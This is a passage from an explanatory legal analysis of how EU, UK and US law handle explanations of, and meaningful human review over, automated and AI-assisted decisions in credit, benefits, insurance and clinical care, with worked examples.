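The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules on explaining and overruling decisions, but they apply mainly to decisions that nobody properly reviews. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An institution may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, as a benefits authority normally would, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them.

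Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which can help courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, were among those who doubted that the right existed.

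An institution might try to avoid both articles by having an employee approve every output. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an institution cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA denied making a decision and the lender didn't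 know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to a benefits authority whose staff nearly always follow them.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument about explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. It claimed trade secret protection for the rest.

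The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the Austrian court confirms that the score CK received differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

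Paragraph 62 of the ruling comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. For profiling like CK's, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" that telling her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result is transparent and intelligible enough. Companies can therefore offer counterfactuals with some confidence, but the ruling doesn't oblige them to. The word "could" leaves the assessment to the Austrian court, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation. The binding answer at the end of the ruling includes the duty to explain the procedure and principles but does not mention variations.

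A true counterfactual can also fall short of that duty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator requires 50 points. CK gets 10 points for being under 26, 15 for her district and 20 for her payment history, for a total of 45. At 26 she would have got 20 for her age, and in another district 25 for her address. Either change would have given her 55 points and the contract. If the company mentions only her age, she won't learn that it also marked her down for where she lives. A short letter that listed the data used and gave both counterfactuals would fit the ruling much better.

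The Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. In the invented example, CK could then have worked out every counterfactual herself. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's account. The Court did not make this list a general requirement. It pointed out that CK has a separate right to check her personal data. That right is little help to someone who is given a false explanation of a score based on correct data.

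A regulator or court can still check the explanation if the company claims a trade secret. The company must hand over the disputed information, and the regulator or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance in this way, and that the balancing should not end in a refusal to provide any information.

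Regulators can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. A regulator could therefore rerun the company's model with CK's age or address changed and compare the results with the company's explanation. The ruling allows this kind of check but does not require it.

### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions offer little to someone whose case a person has properly reviewed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of these cases, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it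 is a medical device that needs such an assessment.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) notes that the article covers awareness of a system's limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must also be able to disregard, override or stop an output. They should also be able to interpret outputs correctly, which is the closest the article comes to requiring an explanation. The article doesn't prescribe a type of explanation, so a developer could use counterfactuals, attributions or clear instructions about when the system fails.

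The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it delayed most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The first date therefore applies to a benefits authority and the second to the maker of a diagnostic program.

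Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision made using an AI system if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a person made the final decision. The institution that used the system, not its developer, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could learn that an official relied on a fraud score, but the article does not expressly require the institution to say what would have changed the score.

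The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than that of Article 14. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, the delayed chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, people can already use the right to an explanation. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in Chapter III. An authority could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

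The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it excludes diagnostic software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Annex III does include systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare. Under this article, a patient could therefore ask why a program placed her low in an emergency queue, but not why a program judged her scan to be normal. The GDPR does not give her that right either if a doctor really made the diagnosis, so she depends on national medical law and on what the doctor chooses to tell her.

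The Act can also fail to cover simple programs that do great harm. It defines AI systems by their ability to infer outputs from inputs, and its introduction excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would probably not have counted as an AI system. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions aren't limited to AI systems, so they would be the better protection against a European Robodebt.

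### Clinical software in the United States

American law uses a professional's ability to examine an output as a condition for lighter regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results.
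- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding. To meet the condition about independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for and what inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built it, which data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or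 not it is proprietary.

Most of this information describes the whole model, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment overlooked the model's failure despite having similar information. The FDA adds that seeing clearly how the program's logic applied to the patient will help the professional understand the recommendation. A counterfactual could show part of this, for example that the program would not have listed a kidney drug if the patient's last potassium result had been normal. But the guidance doesn't mention counterfactuals, and a developer could meet the condition by showing which clinical guideline the program matched to the patient.

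The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The invented ward alert uses only age and occasional measurements of lactate and breathing, so it might meet the condition about signals. But it is meant to bring a doctor to the bedside quickly, so it would almost certainly be a device, even with an excellent counterfactual on the screen. Similarly, in one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it does intend to enforce them if the program predicts a problem within the next 24 hours.

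Software that fails a condition is still legal, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which often means satisfying the FDA before sale that the software is safe and effective. This is sensible for urgent alerts, since a regulator has months to examine a model and a doctor on a night shift may have a minute. But review before sale cannot cover changes that a hospital makes later, such as the switch to a new troponin test in Toronto, so someone at the hospital still has to check the model after the FDA's review.

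The guidance is also more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single specific recommendation. Such software normally fails the condition about supporting a decision, because it seems to direct the professional. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the statutory framework has not changed. A single recommendation may be easier to use than a list, but a professional who sees no alternative has less reason to ask what would have changed it, so the condition about independent review matters more in these cases.

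### American laws on insurers' denials

Several states have passed laws to keep an insurer's refusal to pay for care a human decision. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that determination and consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. A Texas law from the same year bars automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity.

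These laws require a person to make the decision but require little explanation of the model. A California patient can object that no physician considered her case, but the law gives her no right to learn that the program would have predicted a longer stay if her record had mentioned that she needed help to stand. The state can inspect the software, which is useful for finding errors across many patients, but an inspection is unlikely to happen in time to help someone who must leave a nursing facility within days.

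Most of the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit would not benefit either, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The lawsuit also illustrates a weakness of any such law. If staff must keep stays close to a predicted length, a physician can formally comply by signing every denial without exercising much judgement. A law could address this by requiring insurers to record how often physicians depart from the prediction and what happens to those who do.

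American bills vary widely in how they word the duty to have a human review AI decisions. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists bills that require "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" or "involvement". Some forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, and others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker. An insurer could meet that last requirement with a quick signature, but a real review would take its doctors much longer.

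### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a relaxation of Article 22. Under the old rule, an institution needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to make a significant decision automatically. The new rules allow such decisions more widely but keep tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. An institution must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

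Institutions previously had to justify automating decisions before they began. Under the Act, the person affected more often has to notice the problem and object, so explanations matter more than they did. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reports. That is an exaggeration, since people keep the right to challenge a decision. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them, so the right to an explanation is less certain in the UK than in the EU.

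These safeguards depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to recruitment. If people make the final decision about each candidate, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Helping to design the scoring model is not enough, and people must be involved in the decision about every candidate, not only those who score well. The same principle should apply to benefits. If officials review only the claims that software marks for payment, the refusals are still automated.

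In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, called for new legislation and stronger safeguards on automated decisions. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes its finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee says reviewers must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the output. Crick adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

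The committee's finding sets a higher standard than a signature. That standard is hard to verify from a single case because a reviewer who agrees with an output may have examined it carefully or not at all. An institution could gather better evidence by occasionally giving reviewers a file with a known error and recording whether they reject the output.

According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ICO told the committee that the challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This may be right about the ICO's own field, but the committee also found that regulators cannot test some systems before release, and that people often do not know that AI affected a decision. Those people will not ask for an explanation of the model's output.

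### A missed diagnosis

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as clear, the doctor agrees, and the patient turns out to have pneumonia. In the EU and the UK, the rules on automated decisions probably don't cover this diagnosis, because a doctor was involved. The patient can still request a copy of her data, which should include the model's output if the hospital kept it. A recorded score just below the threshold for pneumonia could support a complaint that the doctor should have looked more closely.

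Her lawyer might argue that the doctor drew so strongly on the output that the diagnosis was automated, as in the SCHUFA case. That would be a new use of the ruling, and she would need evidence of how the doctor worked. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor has agreed with it 1,000 times in a row, about 100 of those agreements were probably wrong, which suggests the doctor was not examining the images independently. Hospitals that record disagreements would have this evidence, and could also use it to notice the problem before it harms a patient.

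In the United States, the model counts as a medical device because it analyses a medical image. It therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis of its output, and the doctor may have no explanation of that output. In all three places, the law leaves the doctor free to reject the output, but the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to think this freedom is enough for the doctor to catch the mistake.

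### An automatic refusal

The benefit claimant whose account also held her mother's savings has stronger rights. An EU authority needs a law authorising automated decisions before it can refuse her claim automatically, because she has no contract with the authority and is hardly free to refuse consent. Without such a law, the refusal is unlawful even if the authority explains it well.

If there is one, she can ask for an explanation. The authority might reply that she would have qualified with lower savings. An Austrian court could find that information transparent enough under paragraph 62, but it would not reveal the mistake about her mother's money. She needs the recorded balance and its source to find that mistake, and her right to see her personal data covers both.

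However, she may discover it too late, because the GDPR normally gives an institution a month to answer a request and she might have only four weeks to object. A fuller refusal letter would avoid this problem. Paragraph 62 does not require one, although national administrative law may require reasons with the decision.

She then needs an official who can act on her objection. If the computer system lets staff correct the balance but has no field for money that belongs to someone else, the official may agree with her and still be unable to approve the claim. Human intervention under Article 22 or the UK's safeguards would then be useless to her.

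American claimants have no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Constitution protects some of them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it ends their payments. The ruling applies whether a person or a program made the mistake. While her payments continued, a recipient could use the hearing to show that money counted as hers belonged to her mother. Someone applying for the first time has a weaker claim, because the case concerned people who were already receiving benefits.
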